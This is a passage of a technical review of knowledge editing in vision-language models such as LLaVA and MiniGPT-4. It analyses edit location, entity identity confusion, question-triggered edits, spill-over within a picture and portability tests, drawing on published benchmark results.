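The Lily Tomlin test matters most and would be cheap to run, because researchers could reuse EC-Bench's existing text questions. After the Webb edit, they could ask the question that belongs to another actor's edit and measure how often "Joseph Cotten" comes out. Let $s_e$ be the score for the new name on the question about the old entity, $s_o$ the score for the same name on the question about another entity, and $b_e$ and $b_o$ the unedited model's scores on those questions. Then

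$$D = (s_e - b_e) - (s_o - b_o)$$

is the part of the confusion that is specific to the old entity. A pure name link would make $D$ as large as the whole rise in the EIC score. A pure question trigger would make it close to zero. Because the same answer is scored in both questions, the partial credit for completing a famous name would largely cancel out.

The link to the new name might spread to people whom the model represents similarly to Webb. Testing some actors who resemble him and others who don't would show whether the model uses the new name less often as the resemblance weakens.

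Venhoff and colleagues copied internal activations from a text-only model into a vision-language model to find out which ones it needed to recall a fact. Researchers could run a similar experiment on the edited model by taking its hidden states for Webb's photograph, at a layer before the edit, and copying them into the same model while it processes a photograph of Lily Tomlin. If the model outputs "Joseph Cotten" only after the copying, something in the states for Webb's photograph is producing the name. Repeating the experiment with states from a text that mentions Webb would then show whether the cause is the model's representation of him or just the picture's visual features.

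## Whether editing earlier layers changes the binding

The default edits to LLaVA's last layers probably come too late to change whom the model recognises, so Wu and colleagues also tried editing earlier layers. Entity identity confusion (EIC) fell sharply, but their other tests give much weaker evidence that the model now recognises the person in the photograph as Joseph Cotten.

### Recognition first, facts afterwards

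The experiment rests on a two-stage account of how language models recall facts. In the text question "Which role is Jack Webb best known for?", the name spans several tokens, none of which identifies him alone. Attention in the early layers first combines them into one representation of Webb. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers then add facts about him, and later layers pick out the one that answers the question.

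When given a photograph, the model has to build its representation of Webb from image vectors instead of a name. This first stage is the image-entity binding, and the second stage uses entity-entity relations.

An edit made after the first stage acts on a state that already represents Webb, so the account predicts that it will only relabel him. An earlier edit could change more than the label, but it might not, because producing the new name is still enough to satisfy the training objective.

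No later attention block uses the output of layer 31, the last layer, so its feed-forward block can affect only the next token that the model predicts at each position. Fine-tuning this layer can therefore change only which words a given internal state produces.

### The editing-location experiment

Wu and colleagues moved fine-tuning and MEND to earlier layers in LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. They left out IKE and SERAC, which don't edit particular layers of the original model. All scores below are percentages.

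| Model and method | Edited part | Efficacy | EIC | Image locality | Old binding | New binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, unedited | None | 32.4 | 26.1 | 100.0 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuning | Layer 31 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 24.3 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuning | Layer 5 | 99.5 | 45.1 | 38.7 | 68.8 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuning | Projector | 99.9 | 26.1 | 18.8 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| LLaVA, MEND | Layers 29–31 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 86.8 | 92.1 | 38.8 |
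| LLaVA, MEND | Layers 15–17 | 98.6 | 59.7 | 97.2 | 92.6 | 43.9 |
| LLaVA, MEND | Projector | 70.7 | 26.1 | 48.1 | 87.6 | 54.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, unedited | None | 29.4 | 31.8 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 38.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, fine-tuning | Layer 31 | 100.0 | 69.7 | 47.1 | 51.0 | 38.9 |
| MiniGPT-4, fine-tuning | Layer 10 | 82.2 | 42.3 | 60.6 | 76.2 | 46.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, fine-tuning | Q-Former | 100.0 | 31.8 | 19.8 | 65.5 | 39.5 |
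| MiniGPT-4, MEND | Layers 29–31 | 99.4 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 76.9 | 37.6 |
| MiniGPT-4, MEND | Layers 1–3 | 87.2 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 72.0 | 42.0 |

Wu and colleagues call all the earlier language-model edits "shallow", but the layers they edit vary widely in depth. With MEND, they edit layers 1 to 3 in MiniGPT-4 and layers 15 to 17 in LLaVA, which are in the middle of the model. They don't explain why they chose these layers.

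The table omits MEND on MiniGPT-4's Q-Former because the published scores for that edit are probably wrong. All eight scores are identical to those for fine-tuning the Q-Former, but the new name's tokens average 81.9% probability on the edited picture after MEND and 99.9% after fine-tuning. The MEND row in the main results therefore looks like a copying error. Only its EIC score is certain to be right, because a text question bypasses the Q-Former whichever method edits it.

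EIC fell in all four comparisons when the edit moved from late to earlier language-model layers. If we again assume that each edit causes either complete confusion or none, the share of confused edits on LLaVA falls from 99% to 26% for fine-tuning and from 96% to 45% for MEND. Wu and colleagues describe early-layer edits as close to the unedited model on this test, but the score for layer 5 is still 19 points higher than the unedited model's.

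Failed edits could explain part of the improvement on MiniGPT-4, since moving fine-tuning to layer 10 lowers efficacy from 100% to 82.2%. They can't explain all of it, because by the same rough conversion about a quarter of the edits fail, while the share that cause confusion drops by about 40 percentage points, from 56% to 15%.

Wu and colleagues also plotted EIC against the depth of the fine-tuned layer in LLaVA. EIC is fairly flat over the first few layers, rises faster in the middle and rises very steeply in the deep layers, where it approaches 100%. Editing layer 0 slightly lowers efficacy, perhaps because that layer processes the input directly and any damage there affects every later layer.

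They suggest that the curve turns upwards where the model finishes representing the entity. But if recognition ended at one layer, EIC should jump there and then level off, because all later edits would come after recognition. The jump could look more gradual if the model recognises different entities at different depths. The steep rise near the output would also fit a simpler explanation, that edits depend less on the picture the closer they are to the choice of words.

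### Does the photograph lead to Cotten?

Among the edits to the language model, fine-tuning layer 5 of LLaVA shows the clearest sign of rebinding. It raises the new-binding score from 40.4% to 53.4%, almost as high as the score from editing the projector. An isolated label would not help the model answer questions about Cotten, so at least some of these edits may have bound the picture to Cotten.

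The old-binding score adds little support. At 68.8%, it is only slightly lower than after fine-tuning layer 31, which can't have affected recognition.

Editing layers 15 to 17 with MEND reduces confusion without any clear rebinding. EIC drops by 37.5 points compared with the default location, but the old-binding score stays at 92.6% and the new-binding score is only 3.5 points above the unedited model's. Either an isolated label or a weaker name link would produce this pattern. On MiniGPT-4, fine-tuning layer 10 raises the new-binding score by 8 points, but the old-binding score also rises, to 76.2%.

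MEND on LLaVA's projector gives an even odder result, with the new-binding score reaching 54.3% while the old-binding score remains at 87.6%, as if the same pictures led to both entities. Different edits may account for the two scores, or the old-binding score may reflect a preference for the letter A.

Vision-side edits affect the model's responses to other images far more than MEND edits at layers 15 to 17 do. On LLaVA, image locality is 18.8% after projector fine-tuning, compared with 97.2% after MEND.

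Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the binding scores improve less than EIC, and suggest that multi-step questions are hard even for text-only models. The point at which the model recognises a picture also matters.

### When LLaVA recognises a picture

Wu and colleagues place visual recognition in the shallow layers, but Venhoff and colleagues, whose work they cite, found that LLaVA models recognise pictures in much later layers.

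One study tested 14 vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 1,000 questions each, comparing recall from pictures with recall from names. For models trained on images from the start, the same model answered both ways. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. Accuracy fell from 41% with names to 23% with pictures for LLaVA-MORE-8B, a newer LLaVA model, and from 77% to 73% for GPT-4o. The two Gemma 3 models did equally well either way, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did slightly better with pictures (53%) than with names (49%).

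To find the cause, Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the input that identifies the entity, then used gradients to estimate how much each attention and feed-forward block contributed to the original answer. In the text-only models, the early layers mattered at the tokens of the entity's name, and the middle-to-late layers mattered at the end of the question. When answering from a picture, the LLaVA models used only the middle-to-late layers, while Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both groups.

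The linear probes fit this pattern. They identified the pictured object well at every layer in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, but not in LLaVA. The probes read the hidden states at the question's tokens, so they show at which layer the object's identity reaches those tokens. The image positions may contain it at earlier layers.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that LLaVA recognises the entity only after the early feed-forward blocks, where its language model stores many facts. They tested three LLaVA models, each on 100 questions that the model got wrong from the picture but its original language model got right from the name. They copied the original language model's early feed-forward outputs for the name into the LLaVA model as it processed the picture, which corrected 35% of the answers on average. Copying them to random positions corrected 16%, and moving LLaVA's own later states back to earlier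 layers corrected 13%.

The random result is high for a control, probably because the copied outputs already contain facts about the entity. The 35% comes from the best-performing range of layers for each model, so it may be somewhat inflated. Still, the gap suggests that missing these early blocks is part of the problem.

If so, a model that first writes down what is in the image should recall more, because the name then passes through the early layers as text. When asked to do this, Pixtral-12B improved from 36% to 48% and LLaVA-1.5-13B from 28% to 37%. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model used in EC-Bench, fell from 19% to 18%, and its responses often became less structured.

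The probes used kinds of object, but Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied named entities, mostly celebrities, in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the subject of each of two pictures. At a chosen layer, they copied the hidden states at the image positions from one run into the other. Up to about layer 20, the model usually gave the name that belonged to the copied states. When they copied at later layers, it named the subject of its own picture, because the information that decided the answer had already moved to the text positions. The change came at about layer 17 in one version of LLaVA-MORE and about layer 24 in another.

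By this measure, layers 15 to 17 of LLaVA are early enough for an edit to affect what the model recognises in the image. MEND's unchanged old-binding score at those layers therefore suggests that editing before recognition is complete isn't enough for rebinding.

Late recognition also limits what the new-binding test can show. Even if an edit made LLaVA recognise Cotten perfectly, the model might recognise him too late to recall where he died. Cohen and colleagues noticed that unedited models often gave the subject's own name when asked for the subject's spouse, parent, sibling or child. An edited model might answer "Joseph Cotten" to a question about Cotten's wife for the same reason.

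### Other reasons for the drop in confusion

An edit to the last layer can only change which words the model chooses. Either a name link or a question trigger could cause that change, and both would give an EIC score near 100%. Fine-tuning at layer 5 also does less general damage. LLaVA's text locality is 80.5% there, compared with 59.3% at layer 31, and this difference may account for some of the fall in EIC.

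The mathematics of a single training step suggests another reason why early edits might spread less to text. Let $k_i$ be the input to one weight matrix at position $i$ when the model processes the photograph and the edited question, let $\delta_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output there, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. The step changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i \delta_i k_i^{T}.$$

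If a text question gives the same matrix the input $k'$, its output changes by

$$\Delta W k' = -\eta \sum_i \delta_i \, (k_i \cdot k').$$

The edit therefore spreads to text to the extent that the two inputs are similar. At layer 31, the gradient is zero except at the positions where the model predicts the answer. At those positions, the model is about to name Webb in both the picture question and the text question about him, so the inputs are probably similar.

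At layer 5, the gradient also reaches the image positions, which a text question doesn't have. Venhoff and colleagues found that the image vectors entering three LLaVA language models are nearly at right angles to the vectors for words, with an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.06 to 0.08. If they are still that different at layer 5, the changes the edit makes through the image positions will hardly affect a text question. EIC would then fall even if the edit had only attached a name to the visual features.

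Asking the text question about Lily Tomlin after edits at each depth would show whether depth changes the balance between question triggers and name links. Showing that an early edit had changed the photograph's binding would still require questions about the picture.

### Where to edit newer models

No single layer number is likely to suit every model. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probes could identify the object from the first layers of the language model, so an edit at layer 5 might come after the model has recognised the object. An earlier edit might have to change the vision encoder or the projector, where edits in EC-Bench did the most damage to the model's handling of other pictures.

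In models with early recognition, an edit that did make the model recognise Cotten would do so before the early feed-forward blocks, so the model could use them to retrieve more of his facts. But pictures and names also follow more similar paths in these models, so an edit to an early language layer may affect text questions more than it does in LLaVA. Both points are predictions from Venhoff and colleagues' results. Wu and colleagues varied the edit location only in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two models from 2023.

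An editor could choose the layer by repeating the copying experiment on named people in the model to be edited. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) instead selects layers by how much their feed-forward blocks contribute at the last token of the prompt. The model prepares its answer at that token, so a layer that contributes a lot there does not necessarily help the model recognise the picture.

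Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, recommend nearly the opposite of what Wu and colleagues do. Their method, ScopeEdit, changes the last seven layers and the projector. They chose deep layers because the model's internal responses to an edit are strongest there in LLaVA, BLIP-2, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. This doesn't contradict the two-stage account, since helping to produce the new words can make a layer respond strongly to an edit.

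After a single edit to LLaVA, ScopeEdit scores 60.4% on VLKEB's questions about the new entity's facts, compared with 30.7% for fine-tuning the language model and 55.5% for fine-tuning the vision side. Because ScopeEdit also changes the projector, this result doesn't show that deep-layer edits alone can rebind a picture. Testing the projector and deep-layer edits separately would help, as would the text question about the old entity, which Li and colleagues don't include in their VLKEB results.

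### Editors that change visual representations

Another approach leaves the language model's weights alone and changes the image vectors as they pass through it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced an editor of this kind, VisEdit, in *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*. They measured how much each layer contributes to the answer and found that deeper layers contributed more, drawing mainly on the part of the image the question was about. VisEdit inserts a small trained module just before the high-contribution layers. The module mixes information from the edit into the image vectors, and a second component concentrates the change on the relevant region.

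Like projector fine-tuning, VisEdit can't change answers to text-only questions, so an EIC score would give no evidence about whether the picture now leads the model to Cotten.

*DualEdit* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared edits to image vectors with edits to text vectors at layers 16 to 19 of LLaVA. Changing the image vectors gave the target answer about 96% of the time and left all unrelated text answers unchanged. Changing the text vectors worked slightly more often, at nearly 98%, but preserved only 85% to 92% of unrelated text answers. Image locality for the image-vector edits was 76% to 78%, far higher than after projector fine-tuning in EC-Bench. However, *DualEdit* used MMEdit, whose locality pictures are less similar to the edited ones than those in EC-Bench.

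The finished method, DualEdit, changes text vectors at layer 16 and image vectors at layer 19. Of the layers Shi and colleagues tried, these two produced the target answer most reliably when edited. Layer 19 is just before the point where, in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA's image positions stopped determining the name.

DualEdit applies a stored edit only when the hidden state at the last token of a new input closely resembles the one from the edit. This protects unrelated questions, but the last hidden state of "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" may resemble that of the edited question, because the wording is similar and both questions lead to Webb. If the similarity passes the threshold, the text part of the edit will take effect, and a name link could appear.

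Chen and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and *Beyond Binary Edits* all evaluated their editors on MMEdit and reported only the standard scores for efficacy, generality and locality. *Beyond Binary Edits*, which proposed the robustness definition discussed earlier, trains the edited layer to give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture and question. MMEdit's items don't name an old entity, so they provide no text question that could reveal a name link.

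*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* asks text-only questions after an edit, but its edits change facts, so the text answers are supposed to change. Its analysis still suggests a way to limit confusion. In InstructBLIP, the 50 neurons that contributed most when the model answered from a picture barely overlapped with the 50 that contributed most when the question named the entity in text (0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1). The study's method, DECODE, edits both groups so that the model gives the new fact with or without the picture.

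Changing only the picture group in the Webb edit might keep "Joseph Cotten" out of answers to text questions, but it might not change whom the model recognises. DECODE selects neurons by their direct effect on the answer token, so even the picture group may include many neurons that only help to produce the name.

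## Edits that respond to the question and ignore the image

Asking the edited question about a different picture can help show whether an edit linked a name or made the question trigger the answer. A text question about Jack Webb can't distinguish the two. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of an edit that teaches a model that the boy in a picture is wearing black shoes. When they show the edited model a picture of yellow shoes and ask, "What color are the shoes of this boy?", it still answers "Black". It also answers "Black" to the edited question when there is no picture.

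The edited model ignores the picture when a question resembles the edited one, which Han and colleagues call *transient blindness*. It may still use pictures to answer other questions.

The shoe edit concerns an attribute, not an identity, so there is no old entity whose name could appear in a text question. The closest equivalent of a name link would be a link between colours. If the model had originally seen the shoes as brown, it could have learned to call brown "black". It would then misname other brown shoes but still call yellow shoes yellow. With a question trigger, the model answers "black" whatever colour the shoes are, and even without a picture.

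### Crossing four questions with four pictures

Han and colleagues built a testing framework called De-VQA, which creates new inputs for each edit by recombining questions and pictures. The edited question is $T_1$, and its picture is $I_1$. A text encoder finds $T_2$, the most similar question in the dataset whose answer differs from the edit's, and $I_2$ is its picture. $T_3$ is an unrelated question with its own picture, $I_3$. $T_4$ is an unrelated text-only question, so $I_4$ stands for no picture.

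In the shoe example, $T_1$ and $T_2$ both ask about the colour of a boy's shoes, $I_1$ is the edited picture, and $I_2$ shows the yellow shoes. Suppose also that $T_3$ asks how many boats are in a harbour, $I_3$ shows the harbour, and $T_4$ asks who wrote *Hamlet*.

Combining each of the four questions with each of the four pictures gives 16 pairs. One is the edit itself, and two are the usual locality tests. De-VQA sorts the other 13 into three groups and scores the seven marked with an asterisk.

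| | $I_1$: edited picture | $I_2$: yellow shoes | $I_3$: harbour | $I_4$: no picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T_1$: edited question | The edit | Consistent-image* | Random-image* | No-image* |
| $T_2$: similar question | Consistent-image* | Consistent-image* | Random-image | No-image* |
| $T_3$: boats | Random-image* | Random-image | Usual image locality | No-image |
| $T_4$: *Hamlet* | Random-image | Random-image | Random-image | Usual text locality |

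*Random-image locality* covers questions paired with unrelated pictures, such as the shoe question with the harbour. *No-image locality* covers questions without a picture. *Consistent-image locality* covers pairs in which the question, the picture or both resemble the edit, such as the edited question with the yellow shoes.

The three scores share one formula. If $P$ is the set of scored pairs in a group and $y'$ is the edit's target answer, then

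$$\text{Loc}_P = \mathbb{E}_{(T,I) \in P}\,\mathbf{1}[f(I, T; \theta') \neq y'].$$

The model passes if its answer is anything other than "black". The usual locality scores are stricter because the answer must be the same as before the edit.

### What the new pairs revealed

Han and colleagues use one pair from each group for their main comparison. The table gives their results, in percent, for BLIP-2 on MMEdit's questions about images. The LTE method trains a model to follow edits placed in its prompt.

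| Method | Efficacy | No image ($T_1I_4$) | Random image ($T_1I_3$) | Consistent image ($T_2I_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 99.9 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 58.7 |
| SERAC | 99.6 | 27.9 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| LTE | 100.0 | 29.5 | 32.3 | 61.3 |
| LiveEdit | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 67.3 | 100.0 | 33.3 | 73.4 |

Methods that score about 99% on the standard measures mostly score below 50% on the new tests. Han and colleagues found especially low scores for SERAC, LiveEdit and LEMoE (which gives edits their own small expert networks). All three scored below 30% without an image, below 10% with a random image and below 20% with a consistent one.

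The detailed results don't entirely support that summary. On VLKEB, SERAC scores 33% with a consistent image. LEMoE's results are also hard to believe. It scores zero on all three tests, which means it always gives the edit's answer when the picture is wrong or missing, yet it gives that answer only 24% to 43% of the time for the edited picture.

SERAC scores low because its classifier reads only text, so it treats the edited question the same way whichever picture comes with it. Vision-side fine-tuning changes only how the model processes images, so it automatically passes the no-image test and can't affect the text question about Webb.

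The table's only consistent-image pair, which combines the similar question with its own picture, makes some methods look better than they are. If we keep that picture but replace the similar question with the edited one, MEND's score falls from 58.7% to 6.0% on BLIP-2 and from 82.8% to 1.0% on MiniGPT-4, so the question's exact wording must have a large effect.

#### Question triggers in identity edits

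The VLKEB results matter more for the Webb edit, because VLKEB's edits change who or what a picture shows. Han and colleagues asked MiniGPT-4 the edited question about an unrelated picture. The model gave the edit's answer 94% of the time after fine-tuning and 95% after MEND. A name link can't explain this, because the old entity isn't in the picture or the question. Identity edits can therefore make the question alone trigger the new answer, at least in this model.

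The narrow trigger that EC-Bench's locality tests could miss now looks more likely, which weakens the case that a name link is the only cause of entity identity confusion. A name link could still exist alongside the trigger.

The results without a picture are harder to interpret. After fine-tuning, MiniGPT-4 gave the edit's answer to the edited question 99.6% of the time, as we would expect if the question's wording triggers the answer. After MEND, it never gave that answer to the edited question, although it did give it to the *similar* question 72% of the time. If wording were the trigger, the exact question should produce the answer at least as often. Every version of the method that Han and colleagues built on MEND also scored 100% on this test, so the MEND result may come from an error in how they ran or scored the test.

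If the MEND result is real, its trigger works for the edited question only when there is a picture. Such a trigger would not explain well why MEND has a high confusion score on EC-Bench's text-only questions, and a name link would be a more likely explanation, so this test is worth repeating.

### Why an edit can leave the picture out

A model can fit an edit perfectly without using the picture. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, proved a general result about how much a model loses by ignoring images. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model overall by exactly

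$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V).$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty about the answer, so the difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known.

The shoe edit has one question and one answer, so the question alone determines the answer. Both terms are therefore zero, and a model that ignores the picture does as well as one that uses it. Suppose we add an equally common example that asks the same question about the yellow shoes, with the answer "yellow". The question alone now leaves one bit of uncertainty, which the picture removes, so a model that ignores the picture does one bit worse than one that uses it.

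MEND's penalty for changing unrelated answers does little to make the edited model use the image. The examples it covers come with different questions, so the wording alone is enough to distinguish them from the edit.

#### Tracing the influence of image tokens

Han and colleagues also look for the fault inside the model. They start from the final hidden state that produces the answer and work backwards through the layers. At each step, they score how much attention contributed to the current state. If the score is high enough, they add the tokens that received the most attention to a list of influential tokens. They then compare the total scores of the image tokens and text tokens on the list.

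As a check, they masked every token not on the list. Masking these tokens in only the top four layers preserved at least 87% of performance, which suggests that the method finds tokens that matter in those layers.

In the unedited models, image tokens keep a strong influence in layers beyond 29. After a MEND edit, which changes the last three layers, the image tokens' influence drops sharply and text dominates. For consistent-image inputs, the edit also changed the model's outputs at image positions only about 2% as much as at text positions.

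These measurements fit a question trigger, but they don't rule out a name link. By the last layers, a model may already have moved the person's identity from the image positions to the text positions, as LLaVA does. An edit that relabelled Webb at that point would also act mainly through text positions. The contribution score is also hard to interpret, because one part of it rises as the attention output gets further from the hidden state, while the other rises as the two point in more similar directions.

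### Training the edit on other pictures

The proposed remedy adds the missing examples to MEND's training. Han and colleagues penalise any change in the model's output for three inputs: the edited question with an unrelated picture ($T_1I_3$), the edited question without a picture ($T_1I_4$), and the similar question with its own picture ($T_2I_2$). For each such input $x$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}^{M}_{\text{loc}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

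which is zero if the edited model gives every possible answer the same probability as before. The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_e + \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} + \mathcal{L}^{M}_{\text{loc}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_e$ rewards the edit's answer and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ is MEND's usual penalty for changing unrelated answers. With the new penalty, a model can no longer do well by giving "black" whenever it gets the shoe question.

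The next table shows the effect on MMEdit's questions, as the percentage of inputs on which the model avoids the edit's answer.

| Pair | BLIP-2, MEND | BLIP-2, new loss | MiniGPT-4, MEND | MiniGPT-4, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question, unrelated picture | 7.0 | 48.5 | 3.0 | 62.0 |
| Edited question, no picture | 4.0 | 37.5 | 8.5 | 76.0 |
| Similar question, no picture | 18.5 | 60.0 | 23.0 | 88.0 |
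| Edited question, similar question's picture | 6.0 | 25.0 | 1.0 | 52.0 |
| Similar question, edited picture | 1.5 | 36.5 | 2.5 | 64.5 |
| Similar question, its own picture | 58.7 | 76.4 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

Han and colleagues report an average improvement in locality of 17%. This matches the gain over MEND in percentage points, averaged over both models, both datasets and nine pairs (the seven new and the two usual). The gain ranges from 7 points for MiniGPT-4 on VLKEB to 30 points for the same model on MMEdit. Three of the nine pairs are of kinds used to train the method, so part of the gain comes from tests that resemble its training.

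Efficacy falls by at most 3.5 points, but the ordinary image locality score can fall further, from 95.6% to 80.5% for BLIP-2 on MMEdit. As in the yellow shoes example, BLIP-2 still gives the edit's answer 75% of the time when it gets the edited question with the similar question's picture.

Similar questions about the edited picture are another weak point. Han and colleagues attribute this to difficulty telling fine details apart. The training loss also leaves out this pair. Some apparent failures may be correct answers. In the shoe example, the similar question asks about the same thing as the edited one, so "black" is the right answer for the edited picture. That answer would count as correct in a text generality test but counts as a fault in De-VQA, so a higher score on this pair isn't always an improvement. The same conflict must be common in VLKEB, where many questions are different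 ways of asking who or what a picture shows.

### Questions with no right answer

Asking a model the colour of a boy's shoes with no picture, or with only a picture of a harbour, may seem unfair because no colour would be correct. The yellow-shoe test avoids this objection because its question matches its picture.

De-VQA also avoids part of the problem by not requiring any particular answer. But an unedited model might guess "black" too, since black shoes are common, and De-VQA would count that guess as a fault. Han and colleagues don't report how often the unedited models gave the edit's answers. The omission matters most for colour and yes-or-no questions, and less for VLKEB, where a model is unlikely to guess "Joseph Cotten" by chance.

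Unedited models also often fail to notice that a picture is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures from visual questions in 20 categories and asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to answer them. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind common in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. An edit may therefore change what a model makes up about a missing picture without being the reason it makes something up.

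This also limits what the new loss can achieve. Because the loss preserves the model's original output, a model that hallucinated brown shoes when the picture was missing should continue to do so. That output would count as perfect locality even though it isn't a good answer.

A good response to a missing picture is to say that it is missing, and models can learn to do this. Ahmed and colleagues trained models on each question with four inputs: the correct picture, a blank one, a wrong picture of the same general kind and a wrong picture of a different kind. They trained the models to answer when given the correct picture and decline when given any of the other three. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the rate of unsupported answers to invalid pictures fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

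The training eliminated unsupported answers to blank pictures, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong pictures of the same general kind. People also find these harder to judge, as two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 blank ones. The training also made the models sometimes refuse to answer questions about valid pictures. For one model trained four times, the rate of these refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

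An editor could use the same targets to teach the model to decline the shoe question when it comes with the harbour image or no image. De-VQA's random-image and no-image tests would then have correct answers.

### Edits that spill over within one picture

An edit can also respond to the picture and ignore the question. De-VQA tests for this with an unrelated question about the picture used in the edit. On BLIP-2, MEND passes this test 68% of the time when it edits the language model but only 12% when it edits the vision side.

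*Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* (Zeng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FGVEdit, a benchmark for such cases with 11,112 samples based on pictures that show several things at once. In one example, the edit concerns the colour of a fire hydrant, which should be red. The model's answer should follow the edit when it is asked whether the hydrant is the same colour as Christmas, but its answer to an unrelated question about how many colours a cone in the same picture has should not change.

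To sort the questions, Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether changing the edited answer would affect the answer to each of the others. Their main score, *specificity*, averages two results:

$$\text{Specificity} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_{\text{in}} + M_{\text{out}}\right).$$

$M_{\text{in}}$ is the share of related questions that the edited model answers correctly, and $M_{\text{out}}$ is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same.

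Zeng and colleagues found that after fine-tuning of the language model, LLaVA-NeXT has an efficacy of 84.0% but a specificity of only 21.82%. The low specificity could come from failing to extend the edit to related questions, from spill-over to unrelated ones, or from both. But even if the model got every related question wrong, $M_{\text{out}}$ could be no higher than 43.64%, so the edit must have changed more than half of the answers to unrelated questions about the same picture.

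*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* reports accuracy on related questions separately from preservation of unrelated answers. After language-side fine-tuning, BLIP-2 answers 12.6% of the related questions correctly and keeps 35.9% of its unrelated answers. The newer models Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 keep 23.4% and 17.6% of their unrelated answers after the same kind of edit, and only 7.9% and 4.9% after vision-side fine-tuning. These scores don't show whether the changed answers repeat the edit's answer, so general damage to the model could explain some of the changes.

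Zeng and colleagues improved SERAC by replacing its text-only classifier with one that takes both the image and the question. Specificity rose from 31.4% to 52.2% on LLaVA-NeXT, and BLIP-2's image locality on MMEdit's questions rose from 2.9% to 98.1%.

The classifier still needs a similarity threshold above which the edit applies. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this threshold with VICE, a method that stores edits outside the model and retrieves them by comparing both pictures and questions. At a threshold of 0.50, the edit carried over to 98.4% of related pictures, but image locality was only 75.0%. At 0.85, the edit carried over to only 65.3%. A threshold of 0.65 kept both scores near 97%. The yellow shoes would be a harder test, because the picture and the question can both closely resemble the edit while the correct answer is different.

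## Whether a corrected name brings the entity's facts with it

Unlike most of the tests so far, which check for signs that an edit has gone wrong, a portability test checks for a sign that it has worked. If the model now recognises the man in the photograph of Jack Webb as Joseph Cotten, it should be able to answer questions about him using facts about Cotten it learned before the edit. An isolated label, a question trigger or a link to Cotten's name alone wouldn't give it those facts, so a right answer is good evidence of rebinding, as long as the model answers immediately and the question doesn't give the answer away.

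### What a failure can mean

A wrong answer is harder to interpret. Suppose that an edit rebinds the picture in a share $b$ of cases, that the model knows a share $k$ of the facts when it is given the entity's name, and that it can recall a share $r$ of those facts when it has only a picture of an entity it recognises. If the three are independent and we ignore lucky guesses, then

$$\text{portability} = b \, k \, r.$$

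A score of 20% could mean that most edits failed to change which entity the model recognises in the picture. It could also mean that every edit succeeded, but the model knows only 40% of the facts and can recall half of those from a picture.

*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) found that unedited models recalled about half as many facts when they had to rely on an image of the entity instead of its name. Newer models that reason before answering may do better. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) tests four of them, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, on 1,257 questions that identify an entity only through its picture. Most of their errors came from misrecognising the entity, and they answered most of the questions they had missed this way correctly once they were given its name. In such models, a low portability score would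 be stronger evidence against rebinding, but a high score would be weaker evidence for it, because a model that had only linked the image to the new name could write out that name first and use it to recall the facts.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) describes a control that could separate these causes. When a model recognises the entity in a picture but gets a factual question about it wrong, the researchers repeat the question with the same picture and add the entity's name to the text. If the model then answers correctly, they classify the fact as unrecallable from the image. If it doesn't, they classify the fact as unknown. Asking an edited model the same question with Cotten's name in it would give an estimate of $k$. EC-Bench doesn't include this control for its new-binding scores, which most methods barely raise.

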